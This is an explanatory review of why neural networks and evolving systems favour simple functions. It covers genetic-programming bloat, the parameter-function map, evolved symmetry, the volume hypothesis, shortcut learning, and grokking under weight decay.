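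Having to copy themselves also made it harder for programs to solve the tasks. When the system did the copying, more than 96% of runs, on average, solved each quadratic task, compared with about 50–60% when programs copied themselves. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21–31% with system copying and 4–7% with self-copying. Programs copied by the system could use all 32 bytes for the calculation, and the copying never went wrong. Neural networks are similar to these programs because they don't have to use any of their weights for reproduction.

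### Programs that grow without doing more

In genetic programming, a method for breeding programs that solve a given problem, the surrounding software also copies the programs. The score often counts only correct answers, so longer programs aren't penalised. The programs tend to grow enormously, a problem known as bloat, which suggests that selection by itself doesn't favour short code. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition of bloat: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

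Many of these systems write a program as a tree, where each node combines the results of the branches below it. To make a child, the software replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another, an operation called crossover. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) used crossover to evolve trees for a small logic problem with 64 possible inputs. The trees kept growing after they had solved it. In one run, a perfect program at generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. Another at generation 500 had 16,831 instructions, of which 141 affected its output, and the working parts of the two programs looked much alike.

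One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Crossover cuts each tree at one random place, however large the tree is. If 111 of 222 instructions matter, half of all cuts hit one that matters, but if 111 of 15,495 matter, fewer than 1% do. But in Avida, mutations occur at a fixed rate per instruction, so useless code adds mutations without protecting the useful code. This protection therefore depends on how variation works, as well as on the absence of a length penalty.

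Langdon found strong evidence for protection. Large trees contained many branches that gave the same output for every input, so changes below them rarely affected the score. In the 500 generations after the whole population had first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children had changes only below such a branch. About 0.4% of these children scored worse than perfect, compared with about 40% of the few children with changes elsewhere. For 90% of the children that scored worse than perfect, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average. Selection removed these children, which raised the average size of the next generation.

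*The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested the protection explanation in several experiments and found it incomplete. The paper attributes bloat mainly to how good solutions are distributed among possible programs. Langdon and Poli (1997) explain in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that once a search has found a good solution and better ones are rare, most surviving programs are other versions of the same solution. Long versions far outnumber short ones because there are many ways to add useless code, so random changes that keep the score tend to lengthen the program.

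Useless code may also spread because it sits next to useful code and is copied with it. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews this explanation and the others. They are compatible, and all require selection. Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection in a task where a simulated ant follows a trail, and found that selection caused the growth. In Langdon's later experiment, tree size drifted up and down when selection was turned off.

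Bloat may limit itself. Once trees are so large that crossover almost never damages the working code, all the children score equally well and selection has nothing to remove. Langdon estimated that this would happen when tree size was roughly the number of trees in the population multiplied by the size of the working code. For populations of 50, that came to about 25,000 nodes. In ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, the average size was typically about 42,500 nodes, which is fairly close for a rough estimate. Some trees grew far larger, up to 115 million nodes.

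Bloated programs are complex only in the length of their code. Banzhaf and Bakurov simplified evolved trees by replacing large branches with smaller ones that gave the same outputs, and found much smaller working programs inside. They conclude that bloat adds to the code that evolution manipulates, not to the part that determines behaviour. So selection can produce a huge program that computes a simple function, just as a lookup table with a million rows can compute parity.

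People who use genetic programming often restore a length penalty by subtracting points for size or by preferring the smaller of two programs with equal scores. AI developers sometimes penalize length in training too. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) describes a form of genetic programming that instead fixes the length in advance, which helps control bloat by limiting the space that evolution can search. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives another reason to limit size when evolving formulas to fit data. Allowing larger formulas gives the search more formulas to choose from, which weakens the mathematical guarantee that a formula that fits well will also work on new data.

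## Why do neural networks prefer simple functions?

The RNA strands and Tierra programs shrank because shorter ones could be copied faster. This can't explain why neural networks prefer simple functions, because ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for having a long description.

Networks can do well without penalties such as weight decay, which developers sometimes add to the loss to discourage large weights. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews experiments in which Zhang and others (2017) trained image-recognition networks without weight decay and two other common aids. The networks became only slightly worse at classifying new images. Zhang and others also trained such networks on randomly labeled images, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. This shows that they could have memorized the correct labels and reached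 an equally low loss. When trained on the correct labels, they instead learned rules that worked on new images.

### Counting the ways to compute a function

One explanation starts from the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of a network's weights to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Suppose a computer stores all the weights of a network as 1,000 bits. The network computes a certain function whenever ten particular bits have the right values, whatever the other 990 are. That function takes up 2^990 of the 2^1000 possible settings, a fraction of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand. A function that needs 20 particular bits takes up about one in a million, so a random draw would produce the first function about 1,000 times as often, even though both networks have the same number of weights.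 In general, a function that fixes k bits and leaves the rest free takes up about 2^(−k) of the possible settings.

Real weights are rarely either fixed or free, but we can count the precision they need in the same way. A weight that only needs the right sign takes one bit, and a weight that must lie within a particular thousandth of its range takes about ten. The function that always outputs 0 needs very few bits. Adding one strongly negative number at the last step is enough to produce it, and the earlier weights can then vary widely without changing any answer.

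This counting explains why some functions are common, but not why the common ones should have short descriptions. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give an argument that covers any fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs:

1. Run the rule on every possible input and count how often each output appears.
2. Give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more common outputs. A standard coding method gives an output with probability P a codeword of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits, so an output that comes from one input in 1,024 gets 11 bits.
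3. To recover an output, rebuild the table of codewords from the rule and look up the output's codeword.

The codeword and a short program for rebuilding the table are together a complete description of the output. A common output has a short codeword, so its Kolmogorov complexity can't be high. Equivalently, a complex output has to be rare. Dingle and colleagues estimate this complexity by compression, which gives them an approximate bound:

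P(x) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, K̃(x) is the estimated complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the rule but not on x. The maximum probability falls exponentially as complexity rises. One of their tests used the rule by which an RNA sequence of 55 nucleotides folds into a pattern of bonds. For this rule a was 0.32, so ten more bits of estimated complexity lowered the maximum about ninefold. Half of all sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the possible patterns. The bound also worked well for a model of the daily biological clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants.

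The bound is an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. For example, copying one particular digit is a simple function, but it is very rare among random transformers on long inputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output's probability falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so these unexpectedly rare outputs can't account for much of the total probability.

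The bound also doesn't guarantee that a random draw will usually be simple. Each simple output may be far more likely than each complex one, but there may be so many complex outputs that together they are more likely than the simple ones.

The rule also has to be simple for simple outputs to be more common. Dingle and colleagues tried a rule that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a grid of random +1s and −1s and keeps only the sign of each result. Some outputs were much more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because they depended on the details of the grid. When the researchers built the grid by repeatedly shifting one simple row, simple outputs were more common than complex ones.

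For a neural network, the input is a setting of the weights, the rule is the architecture, and the output is the function the network computes. A few lines of code can describe even an architecture with millions of weights, so we have good reason to expect the bound to apply.

### The same bias in evolution

Genes are also inputs to a rule, which turns them into a molecule or a body. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues tested whether this biases evolution towards simple forms. They simulated populations of 100 genomes, each describing a set of square tiles and which of their edges stick together. The tiles assembled themselves into a shape. Fitness depended only on the shape's size and peaked at 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

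Seventeen of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn. They make up about one in 770,000 of the possible shapes, but made up about 30% of those that took over populations. A symmetric shape repeats itself, so a genome can specify it with fewer rules and leave its remaining bits free to vary. Selection for compression can't explain this result, because every genome had 384 bits, so no shape was easier to copy.

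The bias arises before selection acts, because mutations produce simple shapes more often than complex ones. Suppose that one mutation in a thousand produces a certain simple shape and one in a million produces a certain complex shape. A population that tries 100 mutations per generation will produce the simple shape after about ten generations and the complex one after about 10,000. By then, the simple shape may already have taken over. Johnston and colleagues also drew 100 million random genomes, without selection, and the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those in the evolving populations.

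Natural molecules show similar patterns. Among complexes of six protein units in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, the most common arrangements are simple and highly symmetric. RNA strands of 30 nucleotides can fold into about three million patterns, but the natural strands in a large database had only 17,603 of them. Of these, the patterns that arose more often from random sequences also tended to be more common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). For strands of 100 nucleotides, which the researchers sorted into broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

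This evidence is less direct than the simulation because shapes in nature aren't all equally useful. Symmetry might help a protein work, for instance. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), the same researchers agree that asymmetry can also be an advantage, as it may be in brains, and describe evolution as a balance between the supply of simple forms and selection for particular ones. They had also cautioned that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the bias outside molecules too, in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes.

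Evolution therefore favors simplicity for at least two separate reasons. One is a penalty on length, which ordinary network training lacks. The other is that a large number of genomes produce simple shapes, and this has a counterpart in networks.

### Tests on random and trained networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this counterpart in a network small enough to study thoroughly. The network takes seven binary inputs, passes them through two layers of 40 units each, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38).

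The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the network's weights. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. But some functions appeared many times, and the common ones had lists of answers that compressed well. The network could also compute complex functions, so inability does not explain this pattern. When trained on 1,000 functions chosen at random, nearly all of which would be complex, it learned every one perfectly.

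They then tested whether this bias helps with learning by training the network on 64 of the 128 answers and checking its predictions for the rest. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions agree with any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one at random will do no better than a coin flip on the other 64. The network did much better than that when the target function was simple, but its advantage disappeared as the target approached maximum complexity.

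Valle Pérez and colleagues could not change how strongly the network preferred simple functions, so some other property of the network might have explained its success. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this preference by changing the width of the bell curve from which they drew the starting weights. Their networks had ten layers, with units that apply tanh, an S-shaped curve. When the bell curve is narrow, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs tend to give similar answers. When it is wide, the network becomes chaotic, which means that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and its preference for simple functions is weaker.

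A small weakening can matter a great deal, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α sets the strength of the preference. There are about 2^K such functions, so their total probability is proportional to:

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If α is 0.5, functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion (2^40) times as likely as functions of complexity 20, even though each one is much less likely than a single function of complexity 20.

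Mingard and colleagues found that when the width was 1, the bias toward simple functions and the greater number of complex ones nearly cancelled out. At a width of 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks almost always computed one. Both kinds of network could learn their 64 training examples perfectly. But on simple targets, the chaotic networks made many more mistakes on the remaining inputs, and the functions they learned were typically more complex than the target.

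The training data also affect which function a network learns. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of inputs has a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong 10% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this chance by the probability that random weights give a function of the same complexity. For several targets and training-set sizes, the result predicted fairly accurately the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. On this account, the data rule out most functions, and the bias of the architecture largely determines which of the remaining functions the network learns.

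The same pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range led to more errors on new images. This evidence is weaker because these networks are too large for the full calculation. Changing the range also affects both which functions are common at the start and how training proceeds, and the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

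### Does training add a bias of its own?

Unlike random draws, training passes through a series of functions, and it usually reaches simple ones first. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite a 2017 finding by Arpit and others that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorize noise. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise found in the seven-input experiment that training needed more steps to fit more complex targets.

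A basic model of learning shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of independent features and gradient descent reduces the squared error. The fraction of each feature's correct weight that remains to be learned after t steps is:

(1 − ηλ)^t

Here η is the step size and λ measures how strongly the feature varies across the training data. If ηλ is 0.1 for one feature and 0.001 for another, then after 50 steps about 0.5% of the first and 95% of the second remain to be learned. A pattern that runs through many examples has a large λ because they all push the weight in the same direction, while a quirk of one example has a small λ.

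How quickly a function is learned matters separately from how many parameter settings produce it. Even if two functions filled equal volumes of parameter space, training might find the one that is learned faster and stop there because the loss was already low. The two effects can also favor different functions. In grokking, a network memorizes the training data before it learns the compact rule, so the function learned fastest doesn't always have the shortest description.

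According to the volume hypothesis, weight settings that generalize well make up most of the volume of settings that fit the training data. If so, a network whose weights are drawn at random until they fit all the training data should handle new data about as well as one trained by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues describe two earlier tests of this prediction, with opposite results. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights in this way, with at most 32 training examples, and got worse networks than training produced. Yang and others (2026) used larger training sets and estimated the volumes indirectly. In many of their models, the typical setting that fitted the data did as well as a trained network or better.

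Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They studied image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Guessing weights at random would almost never find a setting that fits 600 images, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings produce each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it in order to visit all combinations equally often.

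For their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would be right 10% of the time, the accuracies on new images were:

| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Volume explains much of how well networks generalize, since a typical random setting of the weights that fits 600 training images gets three-quarters of new images right. But gradient descent still did better. Across three architectures and two sets of images, it led by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 training images and by 5 to 14 with 600. The lead usually shrank as the training set grew, though in one case it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of training matters most when data are scarce. Their results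 don't show whether the lead would disappear with much larger training sets, and such tests are slow, since some of theirs ran for about three weeks. The networks they tested also allowed only two possible values per weight, so they may behave differently from ordinary ones.

Mingard and colleagues come closer to the volume hypothesis, because their predictions from random weights matched trained networks well. They accept that gradient descent may add useful biases of its own, and suggest that these biases probably account for much of the recent progress in large language models.

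Training can also erase the effects of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of many sizes. With plain gradient descent and small steps, every network learned its training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap fell to 4.3 percentage points. With a well-tuned standard recipe, which included larger steps and weight decay, it fell to zero, and accuracy reached 94.2%.

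So how common a function is among random starting weights can't fully explain what a well-tuned network learns. Das and colleagues measured accuracy, not complexity, so the tuned networks may still have had a preference for simple functions. That preference might have come instead from the training recipe, or from features of the architecture that matter whatever the size of the starting weights.

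Volume can even favour a useless function. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses a noisy version of gradient descent, which spends more time near functions that change little when the weights change. In one limiting case of the theory, the function that outputs 0 for every input is favoured, even though its loss may be much higher than other functions' losses. The paper calls this "neural heat death". Ordinary training avoids it as long as the pressure to fit the data is strong enough.

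### Changing the bias

If the architecture causes much of the bias, changing the architecture should change the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the operation each unit applies to its total input. The usual activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Earlier work by Teney and others had traced much of the preference for simple functions to ReLU.

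Teney and colleagues optimized new activation functions by computer. They represented each one as about 50 points joined by straight lines, trained a network with it, and measured the network's performance on held-out data. They then adjusted the points to improve that performance and repeated the process with fresh weights, so the result would not depend on one lucky set of initial weights.

The new activation functions hardly improved image classification. When the search began from ReLU, it ended with a smoother version very similar to the widely used GeLU. The researchers suggest that years of trial and error had already led the field to a nearly ideal bias for this task.

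The results were different when the network had to report the class of the same images as a number, such as an output close to 7 for a picture of a 7. ReLU networks were less accurate at this, and the new activation functions clearly improved their accuracy. The improved networks also computed more complex functions, with complexity measured as the total rise and fall of the output along a straight line between two training images.

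Ordinary networks also did poorly on tables of data, such as customer records. Across 16 datasets, they usually did worse than decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly, and a network biased toward smooth functions is slow to learn such jumps. The new activation functions closed the gap with decision trees, though simple functions were still best for some of the tables. The new activation functions also changed more than complexity, since on one set of images, networks with old and new activation functions differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex.

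Teney and colleagues also report that suitable activation functions can remove the delay in grokking. This suggests the delay comes partly from a mismatch between the usual architecture and the task, so it may not be a general feature of how networks find compact rules.

The best strength for a simplicity bias can differ even between tests on images. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the activation functions and other parts of CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text. Versions with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images that differed from their training data, but worse on images that an attacker had altered to fool them.

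Work by Chang and colleagues also shows how much such findings depend on the measure. They compared how strongly the models responded to coarse and fine detail in an image, and took a higher ratio to mean a stronger simplicity bias. In one model, smoothing the activation function raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 but barely changed a measure adapted from the one Teney and colleagues used, which stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

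### Why should a simple function be right?

The experiments give good evidence that networks prefer simple functions, at least by common measures of simplicity. The claim that this preference explains why networks do well on new data goes further, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that researchers often make it without justifying it.

Classical learning theory does contain a proof about simplicity, but it concerns the set of functions a learner can choose from. Suppose a learner has a list of N functions, fixed before it sees any data, and one of them fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of that function on new data is at most:

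(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,024 functions, 64 examples and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16%. The formula uses only the number of functions on the list, not their content, so the guarantee would be the same if all 1,024 were long, patternless tables of answers. A short list counts as "simple" in this theory because it offers few ways to fit the data by luck.

This guarantee is of little use for large neural networks, which can compute so many functions that the limit on the error rises above 100%. The newer explanations therefore appeal to the simplicity of the particular function the network learns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to success on new data the way the classical theorem does for sets of functions. They add that such a general theorem seems unlikely, because the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used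 to describe it. In their view, calling this appeal to simplicity "Occam's razor", after the old advice to prefer simpler explanations, makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle.

The closest candidates are the PAC-Bayes bounds, which replace the length of the list with a probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues used one that limits the average error of the functions that fit the data, weighted by how common they are among random networks:

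error ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m

P is the probability that a network with random weights fits all m training examples. If all 2^128 functions of seven binary inputs were equally likely, P would be 2^(−64) for 64 examples, and the upper limit on the error rate would be about 89% at 95% confidence. That limit is useless, since guessing gives an error rate of 50%. If random networks fitted the examples once in 1,024 draws, the limit would be about 30%.

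A valid proof can therefore use the preference for simple functions, but the preference helps only if P is large, which requires the data to follow a pattern that random networks often compute. If the correct answers are complex, the same preference makes P small and the limit useless. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about a related group of bounds, which are informative only when functions that fit the data are compressible.

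They consider several justifications for the assumption. The world might be simple in general, but they find this too sweeping to explain much. People might collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the assumption might hold only in particular fields, for reasons researchers would have to establish separately for each. Photographs, for example, have statistical regularities that deep networks may be well suited to find.

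Teney and colleagues' results support the last option, because the same bias was nearly ideal for classifying images but harmful for many tabular datasets. Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of deep networks to the combination of structured data and a preference for simple functions. In their experiments, the preference stopped helping when the target function was complex.

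## When does simplicity produce shortcuts, and when general rules?

A network that prefers simple functions can still learn the wrong one. In a set of bird photographs, most water birds may appear in front of water and most land birds in front of trees. A network could classify the birds by their backgrounds, which is a shortcut. It could also use their beaks and feet, which is a more complicated rule but still works for a duck on a lawn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict which rule a network will learn.

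### Paying for accuracy

For N labelled photographs, the description length is the cost in bits of a model that predicts the labels, plus the cost of correcting its predictions. If the model gave the right label a probability of 1/2, the correction costs one bit. If it gave 1/4, the correction costs two bits, and if it was almost certain of the right label, the correction costs almost nothing. Even the best possible model may need some corrections, so only the excess over that model matters when we compare the others. Marty and colleagues propose that a network learns the model with the lowest total cost:

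total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and D is the average number of excess bits per photograph. The total number of bits includes L once and D once for every photograph.

In an example with invented numbers, the shortcut uses only the background and requires 100 bits plus 0.05 excess bits per photograph. The general rule uses the bird and requires 600 bits plus 0.01 excess bits per photograph. A third model also exploits every quirk of the data, such as which photographer took each picture and which birds that photographer prefers. It requires 2,000 bits but has no excess.

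| Photographs | Shortcut | General rule | Quirk model | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 610 | 2,000 | Shortcut |
| 50,000 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 2,000 | General rule |
| 500,000 | 25,100 | 5,600 | 2,000 | Quirk model |

The general rule takes 500 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.04 bits per photograph, so it uses fewer bits in total after 500/0.04 = 12,500 photographs. The quirk model takes another 1,400 bits to describe and saves another 0.01 bits per photograph, so it uses fewer bits than the general rule after 140,000 photographs. The general rule therefore uses the fewest bits of the three only between 12,500 and 140,000 photographs.

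More data therefore helps at first, because the shortcut's mistakes add up until they outweigh the added complexity of a better rule. Later, more data can hurt, because the photographers' quirks become worth learning too. The quirk model makes the best predictions for new pictures by the same photographers, but it may do badly on pictures by anyone else. Before that point, a preference for simplicity favors the general rule, because the quirks add too much complexity for the few mistakes they prevent.

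The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. If more of the photographs showed ducks on lawns, the shortcut would make more mistakes. With 0.11 excess bits per photograph instead of 0.05, it would lose to the general rule after only 5,000 photographs.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested this theory with images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether each digit was below 5. They ran two main versions of the task:

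- **Colour against shape.** The shape of the digit always gave the right answer. Its colour, red or green, gave the right answer 75% of the time. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when it has few examples and shape when it has more.
- **Shape against watermark.** The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. They also split the images into two equal groups with opposite colour codes, which made colour useless by itself. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of each image revealed its group, but only to a network that had memorized 100 different patterns. A network that combined the pattern with the colour could get every label right, including the flipped ones. The theory predicts that networks will use shape first and the watermark later.

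To predict when the switch would happen, the researchers needed a value of L for each feature. For each one, they made a version of the dataset in which only that feature was informative, and trained new networks on larger and larger subsets of it. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next batch of examples than the final network did. The sum of these differences is an estimate of L. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

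They then trained networks on the full task with different amounts of data. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They repeated this while varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and the values were also close. As expected, networks needed more data to switch to the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize. The main mismatch was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, while real networks shifted gradually and used both features for a while.

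This is good evidence for the trade-off, but the prediction is not fully independent of the outcome, because the researchers estimated L from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature. The result does show that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network will rely on when both are available.

The experiments also used models very different from a large language model. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the images were 32 pixels wide. Each candidate model used a single kind of feature, whereas real tasks have many partly reliable features that a network can combine. Estimating L required training many networks from scratch, which would take a huge amount of computation for a large model. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining, the early training on broad data, makes complex features easier to learn later. If so, a pretrained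 model might stop using a shortcut after far fewer examples than a network trained from scratch.

### Ignoring a more reliable feature

Earlier experiments had made the preference for shortcuts look more absolute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort points, each described by 50 numbers, into two classes. A single cutoff on one of the numbers gave the right answer 95% of the time. Any one of the other 49 was enough to classify every point correctly, but this took six cutoffs because the two classes alternated in seven bands.

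The networks used only the simple number and got about 95% of new points right. When the researchers shuffled the 49 reliable numbers, accuracy hardly changed. When they shuffled the simple one, it fell to 50%, no better than guessing. When they removed the simple one, the networks reached 100%, so they could have used the reliable numbers. With the simple number present, accuracy on the training data was over 98%, so the networks had apparently memorized many of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a rule without exceptions.

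Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images when they joined pictures of 0s to photographs of cars, and pictures of 1s to photographs of trucks. Several standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time when given only the photographs. Two common remedies, combining the answers of several networks and training on images altered to fool the network, also failed.

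Marty and colleagues' results suggest that this preference isn't fixed, because the feature a network uses can change with the amount of data. Their tasks differed from Shah's, though, so we don't know whether Shah's networks would have switched features with more examples. Teney and colleagues' work on activation functions also showed that changing the architecture can weaken the preference.

### How grokking works

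In these experiments, networks trained on different amounts of data learned different rules. In grokking, a single network first memorizes its training data and later learns a general rule, even though the data stay the same.

The standard example is addition modulo 113, where the answer wraps around to 0 after 112. A network can memorize the training sums, or it can represent each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles and the wrapping happens automatically. Researchers who examined networks after grokking found that they used a version of the angle method.

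Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by the cost of large weights. They call the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit. With weight decay, the network minimizes:

loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

Here α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network has memorized its examples, it can still reduce the prediction error by becoming more confident in its correct answers. This requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the less efficient one.

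In this account, grokking needs three things:

1. One circuit generalizes and another only memorizes.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The general circuit takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues checked this in a simple simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never took over. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the network generalized without a delay. They leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn.

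The general circuit is more efficient only if there are enough examples. Its weights stay the same size however many sums it computes, but a memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each new sum it stores. If the general circuit had a total squared weight of 900, for example, and each memorized sum added 1, memorizing would be more efficient below 900 examples. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size.

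Weight decay favors efficiency, as does the extra work of copying a longer genome. Tierra programs and RNA strands could discard almost everything they didn't need for copying, but a network still has to fit all its training examples. When there are many examples, the most efficient way to do that is to learn a rule instead of memorizing each answer.

The theory predicts that a network that has learned the general rule will lose it if it then trains on only a small part of the data. Memorizing so few examples is more efficient than using the rule, even though the rule still fits all of them. Varma and colleagues found that this does happen, and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell sharply below a certain dataset size. As they had predicted, this size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

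They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly above their estimate of the critical size, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six ended up with middling accuracy on new sums, such as 83%. To measure efficiency more directly, they trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. Those networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general method did not.

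### Is weight decay necessary?

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test how much weight decay matters.

Weight decay has a strong effect on grokking in the usual setting. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tried eight strengths of weight decay on addition modulo 97, with ten networks at each strength. None of the networks grokked at the two lowest strengths, 0.001 and 0.01. All of them grokked at strengths between 0.1 and 1, and the time this took fell from about 12,700 steps to 2,100 as weight decay increased. Only three networks grokked at a strength of 2, and none did at 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found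 that weight decay was the most important factor and worked only within a narrow range.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested the mechanism by changing the learning rule. Ordinary gradient-based training led to grokking. Networks trained with several alternatives, including one that uses only the sign of each gradient, did not grok. They fitted the training data but got almost no new sums right. According to the paper, weight decay normally removes weight that makes no difference to the training answers, but a learning signal that does not follow the gradient can keep that weight in place. The amount of such weight left at the end of training completely separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't.

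Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties that favour having few nonzero weights, or weight matrices built from few independent patterns. Networks still grokked on modular addition. With the first penalty, the sum of squared weights even rose while the network generalized. But a penalty leads to the general rule only if that rule is simple in the sense the penalty favours. When the correct answer was a list of mostly zeros, a simple linear model found it with a penalty that favours zeros, but not with weight decay alone.

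In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue more strongly against the weight-decay account. They trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its outputs to help train a second network on addition modulo 107. The second network grokked without weight decay, even though its weights were growing and it had only 20% of the possible sums. Networks trained without a first network's outputs failed to grok with 25% of the sums or fewer, which fits the idea of a critical dataset size.

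Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is necessary, and they conclude that these can't be the main explanation. But the second network got extra information from a network that had already learned a general method, so it didn't have to find one by itself. In their runs without this help, networks trained on 30% of the sums grokked within 15,000 steps with weight decay but not without it.

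Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, isolated the effect of weight size by rescaling the weights after each training step to keep their overall size at a chosen value. Networks grokked across the range of sizes tested, so no particular size was necessary. But the delay before grokking grew exponentially with size, and a 10% increase in size roughly doubled it. The effect was stronger in a network that used attention, the central mechanism in transformers. The effect also changed when the researchers added a common component that rescales the network's internal signals, because the size of the weights then no longer determines the size of the outputs.

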